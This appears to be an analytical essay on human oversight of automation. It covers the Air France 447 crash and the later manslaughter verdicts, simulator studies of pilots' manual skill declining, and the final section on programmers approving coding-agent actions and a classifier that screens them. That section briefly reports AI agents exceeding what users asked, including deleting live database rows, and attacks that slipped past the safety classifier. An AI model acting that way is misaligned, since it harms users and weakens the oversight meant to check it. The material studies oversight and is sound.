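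The BEA used the flight recorders, which a search team recovered from the seabed in 2011, to reconstruct what followed. Some times are approximate.

| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. The flying copilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring copilot says they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law |
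| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers. It reads 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts and sounds without a break for 54 seconds. The flying copilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:12:17 | 132 | The flying copilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again |
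| 2:13:47 | 222 | Both copilots move their sticks at once |
| 2:14:17 | 252 | The ground proximity alarm sounds |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | Impact |

The first pull raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that height an airliner can climb that fast only by losing speed. The monitoring copilot saw the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, with its nose still pointing up and its engines working normally.

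### Why 263 seconds were not enough

The crew had much longer than the pilots at Strasbourg, whose whole descent lasted under a minute. They could not use all of it, however, because a stalled aircraft may be beyond saving well before it hits the water. By about 2:12, 115 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the angle of attack had settled at around 40 degrees. The BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation might perhaps have recovered from there. The Paris court relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain came back. The condition for a rescue was therefore something like this:

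time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < 100 seconds

The crew knew almost immediately that something was wrong, because the autopilot's disconnection set off an alarm. The monitoring copilot noticed the climb within about half a minute. The right action, pushing the stick firmly forward, would have taken seconds to begin. But nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall, so even much more time might not have saved them.

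The crew's own actions also created the time pressure they faced. The blocked probes gave false speeds for 29 seconds on the left-hand display and for at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. The second period might have been shorter if the monitoring copilot, trying to help, had not switched that display to another source just as the original one was about to recover. In alternate law, the A330 practically holds level flight with no pull or push on the stick. The pilots needed to add some thrust, because the automatic system had locked it slightly too low, and to make small corrections to keep the wings level. If they had done little more than that, they would probably have had all their speeds back with the aircraft still near its cruising height.

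Bainbridge had warned that operators who take over in a hurry act on very little information. Flight 447 shows that intervening can itself be a mistake, because the aircraft was stable and the pilots first had to avoid making it unstable. A programmer who sees a coding agent deleting files, by contrast, has to intervene before it finishes.

### What hid the stall

No instrument on the A330 showed the pilots the angle of attack. Pilots normally judge how close they are to a stall from a marker on the speed display, but this marker disappears when the computers reject all three speeds. In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the stall warning. The crew's remaining signs of a stall were a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", a cricket-like noise, and buffet, a shaking of the aircraft. On the A330, buffet occurs only near a stall, but pilots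 had also learned to associate it with flying too fast.

The pilots had to pick out the voice among other sounds. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Two brief stall warnings soon after the autopilot disconnected may also have made the long one seem false. A pilot who believed the aircraft was still in normal law would have thought a stall impossible, and holding the stick back would then have been a mode error. The BEA considers this possible, but the monitoring copilot had mentioned alternate law aloud.

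Worse, pulling up, which was the wrong action, could silence the stall warning. The computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors below 60 knots because the sensors need a good flow of air. As the aircraft fell, the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the flying copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

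The flight director may also have misled the flying copilot. Its crossed bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became wrong and reappeared automatically when at least two readings agreed, whereas a pilot must switch the autopilot back on. Four seconds before the long stall warning, the bars returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, so they pointed slightly up. The BEA thought the copilot probably tried to follow them, but it could not be certain that he had noticed them, and the recorders had not stored their position.

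The fault messages did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the screen showed only the results: the autopilot and automatic thrust had disconnected, and the control law had changed. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flying copilot seems to have feared this. He said he had the impression of flying fast, reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes, all while the aircraft was stalled.

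The monitoring copilot could not easily see what the flying copilot was doing with his stick, because the sidesticks on an A330 sit on the outer sides of the cockpit and are not linked to move together like the control columns of many other airliners. At 2:11:37 the monitoring copilot took control, and the flying copilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned seconds later to a noisy cockpit, and the two men told him they had lost control. He had missed the climb and had no time to ask about it.

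### What the copilots had not practised

All three pilots on flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year or so. But that exercise took place at low altitude, followed a scenario they knew, and produced none of the fault messages that filled the screen on flight 447. The copilots recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed readings, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

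Neither copilot had trained to fly an airliner by hand at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall during their A320 training, but at about 10,000 feet and with advance warning from the instructor. The stall warning procedure for take-off called for full thrust and a nose-up attitude of 12.5 degrees. The BEA suggests that the flying copilot may have remembered this figure and forgotten that it applied near the ground. In the thin air at 37,000 feet, the engines could not supply enough power for the procedure to work.

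Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight. As Bainbridge would have expected, these were no substitute for practice, which the pilots could not get in normal service because the autopilot flew the cruise. Their training nevertheless met the legal requirements.

In the earlier incidents that the BEA studied, other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise never used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They still stayed close to their flight paths and landed safely. Both sides in the later trials could draw on these incidents. They showed that an ordinary crew could survive the failure, which made the pilots of flight 447 look unusually poor, but also that crews did not use the remedy that the manufacturer, airline and regulators were relying on.

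### Recommendations and changes

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, many of them to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It asked for compulsory practice at handling approaches to a stall by hand, including at high altitude, and for training that takes pilots by surprise. It asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. For the rest of the cockpit it wanted EASA to do the following:

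- review whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves, and what it should show during a stall warning
- study a dedicated message for faults such as disagreeing speeds
- decide when a stall warning must be visible as well as audible
- review how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

It also repeated an old request for cameras to record the instrument panel. Investigators of the Strasbourg crash had also been unable to tell what the pilots could see.

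Equipment and training changed first. Before the crash, Air France had begun replacing the type of probe fitted to the aircraft, and it finished ten days after the crash. EASA then banned that type from the A330 and A340. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session covering high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. From March 2010, it required captains to name their relief pilot, who now sits in the left seat and monitors.

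The cockpit recommendations mostly asked regulators to study or review a design, so a regulator could comply without changing anything. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, said the crash had not led to major technical changes, though a photo caption in the same article credits it with changes to safety regulations, pilot training and the use of airspeed sensors. The aviation industry seems to have done more to prepare pilots for confusing cockpits than to improve the design.

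### From dismissal to conviction

On 29 August 2019 two investigating magistrates dismissed the criminal charges against Airbus and Air France. The Paris prosecutor had wanted to try only the airline, according to DW's *Air France, Airbus face trial over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2021). On 12 May 2021 the appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial, at the general prosecutor's request.

At that trial the prosecutors asked the court to drop the charges, and it acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. The judges found that the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors appealed ten days later. At the second trial, in the autumn of 2025, they asked for a conviction and the maximum fine.

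These changes of position come partly from a disagreement between two offices. According to the Paris Court of Appeal, the general prosecutor's office brought the 2023 appeal, and the same office had asked for the trial in 2021. The separate office that prosecutes in the lower court did change its position on Air France, first wanting the company tried and later wanting it acquitted.

Airbus and Air France denied any criminal liability and blamed pilot error, but they disagreed about the pilots' role, as Aviación al Día's *Air France and Airbus face off in court over pilots role* (2025) describes. Several BEA findings support their case. The control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded, and the probes exceeded the certification standard. EASA had studied the icing incidents and decided not to require new probes. Even so, both companies had chosen to replace the existing ones, and Air France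 had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

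*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) sets out the six faults behind the conviction, four by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus had not added a message explaining the cause of the failure, although it knew of earlier incidents in which all three probes were affected. It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the crash. It had rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous", and the higher rating would have allowed EASA to order changes and ground the aircraft. It had also been slow to inform the airlines. Air France had not trained its crews adequately for the failure, and had not turned its pilots' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 into useful guidance.

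The court found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. That certainty is easier to accept for the lack of training than for the lack of a message about the speeds. The copilots made their worst errors in a kind of flying that nobody had taught them. A message about the speeds might have led them to the right procedure and spared them a confusing list, but it would have told them something they had already said aloud.

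Whether the failure was rated correctly is harder to judge. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. This supports Airbus only weakly, because test pilots who expect a failure are not in the same position as a crew surprised by one at night. The BEA had concluded that the rating's assumptions about how pilots would behave did not hold in this accident.

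Each company must pay the maximum fine of €225,000 plus the costs of the proceedings. Insurance Journal puts the fine at a few minutes of either company's revenue. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which rules on the law and does not rehear the evidence. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) argues that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions, but leaves out that prosecutors sought the conviction in 2025. Air France pointed out that courts had already ruled out its criminal liability twice, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. If the Court of Cassation finds a legal error, there could be a third trial.

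### The pilots' share of the blame

Elish used flight 447 as one of her main examples of a moral crumple zone, and the investigators' summary shows why. Five of the six events in the BEA's account of how the accident happened are things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA then lists the training, displays and poor handling of earlier incidents as factors that explain those events. The NTSB had set out its findings on the San Francisco crash in much the same order.

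The appeal court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causes leading from the companies to the crash. If a company has reason to expect that crews will misunderstand a failure, it cannot excuse itself by blaming a crew that did. The same reasoning could apply to any firm that relies on a person to take over from its system. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". SNPL, the main French pilots' union, also welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

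The phrase "solely and entirely responsible" makes more sense as a statement about legal responsibility than as a literal account of the crash's causes. The court itself listed the companies' faults as indirect contributions, which leaves room for other causes, and the flying copilot's pull on the stick was plainly one of them. The pilots fit Elish's description imperfectly, because they had full control of the aircraft's movements but did not understand what it was doing. For that understanding, they depended on displays and training that other people had provided.

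The verdict did not identify any of those people either. The Strasbourg trial had six individual defendants, but the flight 447 trial had only the two companies. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, responsibility should lead back to at least one human who properly understood the system. The court traced it to a fault rating, a missing message and a training programme, but not to the people who had decided on them.

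## What airline pilots forget when the autopilot flies

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their manual skill and their understanding of a process once a machine did the work. Accident reports cannot settle whether this has happened to airline pilots, because they don't compare how a crew flew on the day of the accident with how well the same people flew years earlier. Simulator experiments provide better evidence. They suggest that most airline pilots can still steer by hand, though less precisely than they might, but that many lose track of where they are and what they must do next.

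### A 747 without its computers

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in NASA's Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly without automation early in their careers. The researchers tested hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) separately from the thinking that manual flight requires.

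To test the pilots' hand-eye skills, the researchers removed the automation in stages. First, the autopilot flew a route stored in the flight management computer, which handles navigation. The pilots then steered by hand, following the flight director's bars while the autothrottle managed the engines. Finally, they flew on "raw data", with neither autopilot nor flight director. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way to keep their skills sharp.

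They mostly managed it. On the raw-data approach, one pilot strayed completely off the guidance beam sideways and two strayed off it vertically, but they quickly noticed and abandoned the approach. Pilots had more trouble controlling speed. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table differ on which condition was worse.

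The pilots did much worse at navigation. With the flight management computer off, they had to find their way by tuning radio beacons and following a chart, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. They could still work the equipment but had lost the habit of checking where they were and what came next.

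The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and introduced three instrument faults. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but fewer dealt with it. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and five never checked the other altimeters. When all the airspeed readings became false, much as on flight 447, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

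About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they were using raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't.

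That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers cannot establish it, since a less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and navigate worse. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out mistakes, some of which a real crew would have caught. The experiment found things the pilots could not do, but it cannot show that they had forgotten how, because nobody had measured the same pilots earlier.

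Other experiments partly fill this gap. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues took as their model, researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated significantly. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether. Volz and Dorneich (2020), in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, tested the effect of automation more directly. Their participants planned a flight by hand, had three practice sessions two weeks apart, and then planned by hand again. Performance declined most in the group that practised only with automation and least in the group that practised by hand. The experiment took about eight weeks, so this kind of skill can fade quickly.

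### Sixteen landings a month or two

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a gloomier conclusion about hand skills. They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, which chose them at random so that confident pilots could not volunteer themselves. The pilots belonged to four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flying hours |
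|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul copilots (A320) | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul copilots (A340) | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

The four groups make it possible to separate the effects of recent practice and time since flight school. Short-haul captains had left flight school about six years earlier than long-haul copilots, but they landed seven times as often. If recent practice mattered more than recent basic training, the short-haul captains should have flown better than the long-haul copilots.

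Each pilot flew a ten-minute simulator approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director had failed, so the pilots had to steer by the needles that show how far the aircraft is from the guidance beams. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total flying hours.

Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) reanalysed the same flights in *Stirring the Pot* and found that long-haul pilots' errors were roughly twice as large as short-haul pilots'. They measured the errors in dots, the marks on the scale behind each needle. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off to the side, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 for long-haul pilots. Vertically, short-haul pilots were typically 0.17 to 0.18 dots off, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for long-haul pilots.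 The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, which Airbus instructors discourage.

Average errors of this size are well inside the licensing limit of one dot, but some pilots exceeded it. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul copilots on a similar approach. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the copilots (7%) exceeded the limit at some point, which would have failed them in a licence test.

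The aircraft may explain some of the difference. An A340 weighs more than four times as much as an A320 and approaches the runway faster, and all the pilots with little practice flew the A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers accept that they could not fully separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice. The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* names flight deck automation as the cause, which goes beyond the evidence because both fleets were highly automated. The long-haul pilots landed less often mainly because their flights were longer, so they would have landed rarely even without an autopilot.

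The two studies measured hand skills differently. Casner and colleagues used a fixed standard, counting an error on the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale, usually two dots from the centre. They would have recorded no error for a pilot who was 0.4 dots off, about twice as far as a well-practised colleague. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with colleagues who had more practice, so a pilot who was safe by the fixed standard could still look rusty in their study. The Munich pilots also had worse weather and had not volunteered. Even so, the numbers of serious errors are not far apart, since 2 of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested in the 747 lost the vertical beam entirely. Those pilots' hand skills looked good mainly in comparison with their navigation, where 15 of 16 made a significant mistake.

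### A year away from the cockpit

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA by the cockpit equipment maker Honeywell, examined pilots' thinking skills more closely. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated route from Phoenix to Los Angeles, half in an A320 and half in a Boeing 737. Eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown one 12 to 24 months earlier. The researchers analysed what the pilots said and did in seven situations, such as preparing the cockpit or slowing down at a controller's request.

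Knowledge of the automatic systems faded most. Pilots who had been away were less sure how the flight management system, autopilot, flight director and autothrottle affect one another and what the mode labels mean. Some no longer knew which page of the computer held the information they needed. They also got worse at rules of thumb and the quick estimates that go with them. But they still knew how the flight controls and engines work, what a normal climb or descent looks like, and where the high ground lies around Phoenix.

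These pilots had therefore forgotten more about the automation than about the aircraft. A pilot who cannot remember how two modes interact may give the autopilot a wrong instruction or misread what it is doing, as the trainee on Asiana 214 did.

Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, but those who had been away did no worse than the others. Pilots also differed widely in how well they planned ahead, regardless of how long they had been away. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in equipment and procedures can expose gaps that routine has hidden. A pilot who always does a task the same way may do it automatically and stop using the knowledge behind it. Some pilots may also never have learned the holding pattern well.

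Groups of eight pilots are too small to support many firm conclusions. Suppose four of the eight pilots in one group make a mistake and only one in another does. If the groups were really alike, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 28% of the time. It would take a gap of about six pilots against one to pass the usual 5% test. Each group was also split between two types of aircraft, and the researchers relied largely on their own coding of what the pilots said. Their list of what fades is best treated as a set of good guesses to test in a larger study. It also concerns pilots who had stopped flying and so lost practice both with the autopilot and without it.

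### Surveys and accident records

Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study*, published by Aviation Week, that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, concluded that many pilots relied too much on automation and lacked basic hand-flying skills. The group also found that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology.

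In 2019, the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago asked ICAO to look into pilots' dependence on automation. Their ICAO paper, *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, reports that 92% of the accidents worldwide between 2009 and 2016 that involved managing the flight path included a manual flying error that caused or contributed to the accident. This figure covers only the type of accident in which handling errors are most likely, and it leaves out flights where the pilot took over smoothly from a failed autopilot. The paper also gives no percentage for an earlier period, so it cannot show that pilots have got worse.

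Pilots may underestimate how much their manual flying skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 1998 Australian survey in which 43% of pilots said their manual skills had declined after they moved to more advanced aircraft. It also describes a simulator study in which pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an airline licence.

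Surveys are better evidence of what airlines allow. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 captains and copilots for *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020). Some airlines required full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it when conditions were suitable. Some pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared discipline if they strayed from the ideal path. Rules requiring automation at high altitude prevented any manual practice there, and pilots seldom trained for that phase of flight in the simulator either.

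Sunjoo Advani organised a smaller survey of 23 airlines. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of them, or about seven, admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines said they did know, though Advani doubted some of the answers. About four of the 23 trained manual flying only in simulators. According to one comment, less experienced pilots practised flying by hand less than experienced ones did, so the pilots who most need the practice may get the least.

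"Crisis" is a strong word for this evidence. The respondents were training managers and chief pilots describing their own programmes. Advani's most alarming examples came from outside the survey. At one airline, 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, although their landings were not necessarily bad. A senior instructor also struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, a backup mode that few airline pilots ever need and in which the computers give the pilot much less help.

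### Safer aircraft, rustier pilots

The best argument against alarm is the safety record. If pilots' skills were collapsing, one would expect to see it in the accidents, but fly-by-wire jets, the most automated generation of airliners, have the lowest accident rates of any. Even organisations that worry about manual skill accept that automation has made flying safer, including IATA, ICAO in its paper, and the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016).

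One might not, however, if pilots seldom need those skills. For accidents in which a pilot must take over from a failed system:

accidents = number of takeovers × chance that the pilot fails

Take some invented figures. On an older aircraft, pilots have to take over ten times in 100,000 flights, and 1% of them fail. On a newer one, they have to take over only once, but 3% fail:

10 × 0.01 = 0.10

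1 × 0.03 = 0.03

The newer aircraft has 70% fewer accidents of this kind, although its pilots are three times as likely to fail. Accident rates can therefore fall even as skill fades, but a falling rate does not prove that skill has faded. It also does not prove that automation alone made flying safer, because newer aircraft tend to have better warning systems and engines, and the airlines that can afford them may spend more on training.

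The safety record is still a good reason not to make pilots fly everything by hand again, since that would bring back errors that automation now prevents. But it doesn't justify neglecting practice, because in the example, restoring the pilots' old skill would cut the remaining accidents by another two-thirds without removing any automation.

Casner told Inside Science that more capable automation makes the problem worse, because it pushes pilots further from the work and may be following a plan they do not fully understand.

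### Keeping the skill

Regulators now cautiously encourage manual flying. The FAA's circular on managing the flight path (2022) covers manual flying alongside monitoring, managing the automatic systems and controlling the aircraft's energy. According to Halldale, the agency wants airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. EASA recommends in a bulletin updated in June 2025 that pilots assess the risks before flying by hand. IATA advises them to consider factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue, and to agree beforehand when they will switch the automation back on.

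The FAA also requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, according to the ICAO paper. These include arrivals and departures, slow flight, recovery from a full stall, and flying without reliable airspeed. Simulators are the only sensible place to practise a stall in an airliner, but they are less convincing as a substitute for everyday flying. All the pilots whom Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested had four simulator sessions a year, yet the long-haul captains flew much less accurately than the copilots. This is not a clean test of simulator training, because the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the copilots' had included manual flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest giving long-haul crews more manual training or letting them fly short-haul routes as well.

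The type of practice matters too. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably gives too little practice in scanning instruments, because the flight director's bars show the pilot how to steer. Flying by hand also gives no practice in navigation if the computer still manages the route. An airline can therefore allow plenty of manual flying without its pilots practicing their weakest skills.

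Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots regularly practice navigating and diagnosing faults, possibly on ordinary computers, which are cheaper than full simulators. The faults probably need to be unfamiliar. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better in the experiment than those who said it did not, perhaps because the training repeated a few well-known failures. The researchers also want pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Lubold and colleagues propose teaching pilots to assess themselves, because pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done in the simulator. None of these experiments tested a remedy by training one group of pilots and comparing it with another.

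Airlines use flight data to detect deviations, and respondents to both surveys reported that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear getting into trouble over one. Airlines could remove this obstacle fairly easily by following IATA's recommendation to use the data to find out who needs training, without punishing anyone. An airline that discourages practice still expects its pilots to take over when the autopilot fails, and if a pilot then flies badly, the airline shares responsibility for the lack of practice.

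## Programmers asked to approve a coding agent's actions

Unlike an autopilot, a coding agent chooses each step as it goes, and the programmer often cannot tell what it will try next. Companies that make these agents therefore let programmers approve risky steps one at a time. In a large experiment on this safeguard, people stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

### The loop and its checkpoints

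A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Suppose a programmer reports that a date filter is broken. The model first requests the relevant files, and the software adds their contents to the text the model works from. The model then requests an edit, followed by a command that runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the software passes the error message back and the model tries another edit. The exchange continues until the model gives a final answer instead of another request.

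Some commands can delete data, install programs or send files to another computer, and these effects may not show in the finished code.

A programmer can check a coding agent's work in four ways. Before the agent starts, it can present a plan for approval. While it works, it can stop and ask for approval of a particular action (a "permission prompt"), and the programmer can interrupt it at any time. Afterwards, the programmer can review the finished change, usually as a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed.

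Programmers use some of these checkpoints more than others. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent live and talked most about reviewing its finished work. This may be partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some also set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.

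Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how permissions work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users can reduce the number of prompts with standing rules, but a rule that allows any Python script allows almost anything, because a script can delete files or contact other computers.

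In auto mode, a second language model, called a classifier, takes over most approvals from the programmer. The agent can read files and edit inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick decision and then reconsiders anything it flagged. It receives what the user wrote and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

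### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

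The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they blocked 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

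Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because the two tended to miss the same commands. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught only 6. The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way if a classifier screened commands first. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might read them more carefully, or might trust the classifier and read them less carefully.

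Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the fading attention in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

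There are good reasons to doubt that programmers are this careless with their own work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

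Earlier tests partly address that last point. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier on invented attacks. It missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

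None of this is likely to reverse the result, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of how often programmers would approve a dangerous command on a project that mattered to them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the earlier result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

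### Approvals, rejections and interruptions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The rate alone is not enough to tell whether they read them, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users don't. When nearly every request is safe, careful and careless users have almost the same approval rate. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who clicks "approve" without reading would approve 100%.

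For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the share who read the prompts carefully may be lower than reported.

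About three-quarters of the programmers (76.6%) said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, as long as dangerous commands are easy to recognize.

Many users have also stopped seeing most of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. For these users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

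Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which covered millions of interactions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does without hearing from the user), compared with 5% for new users.

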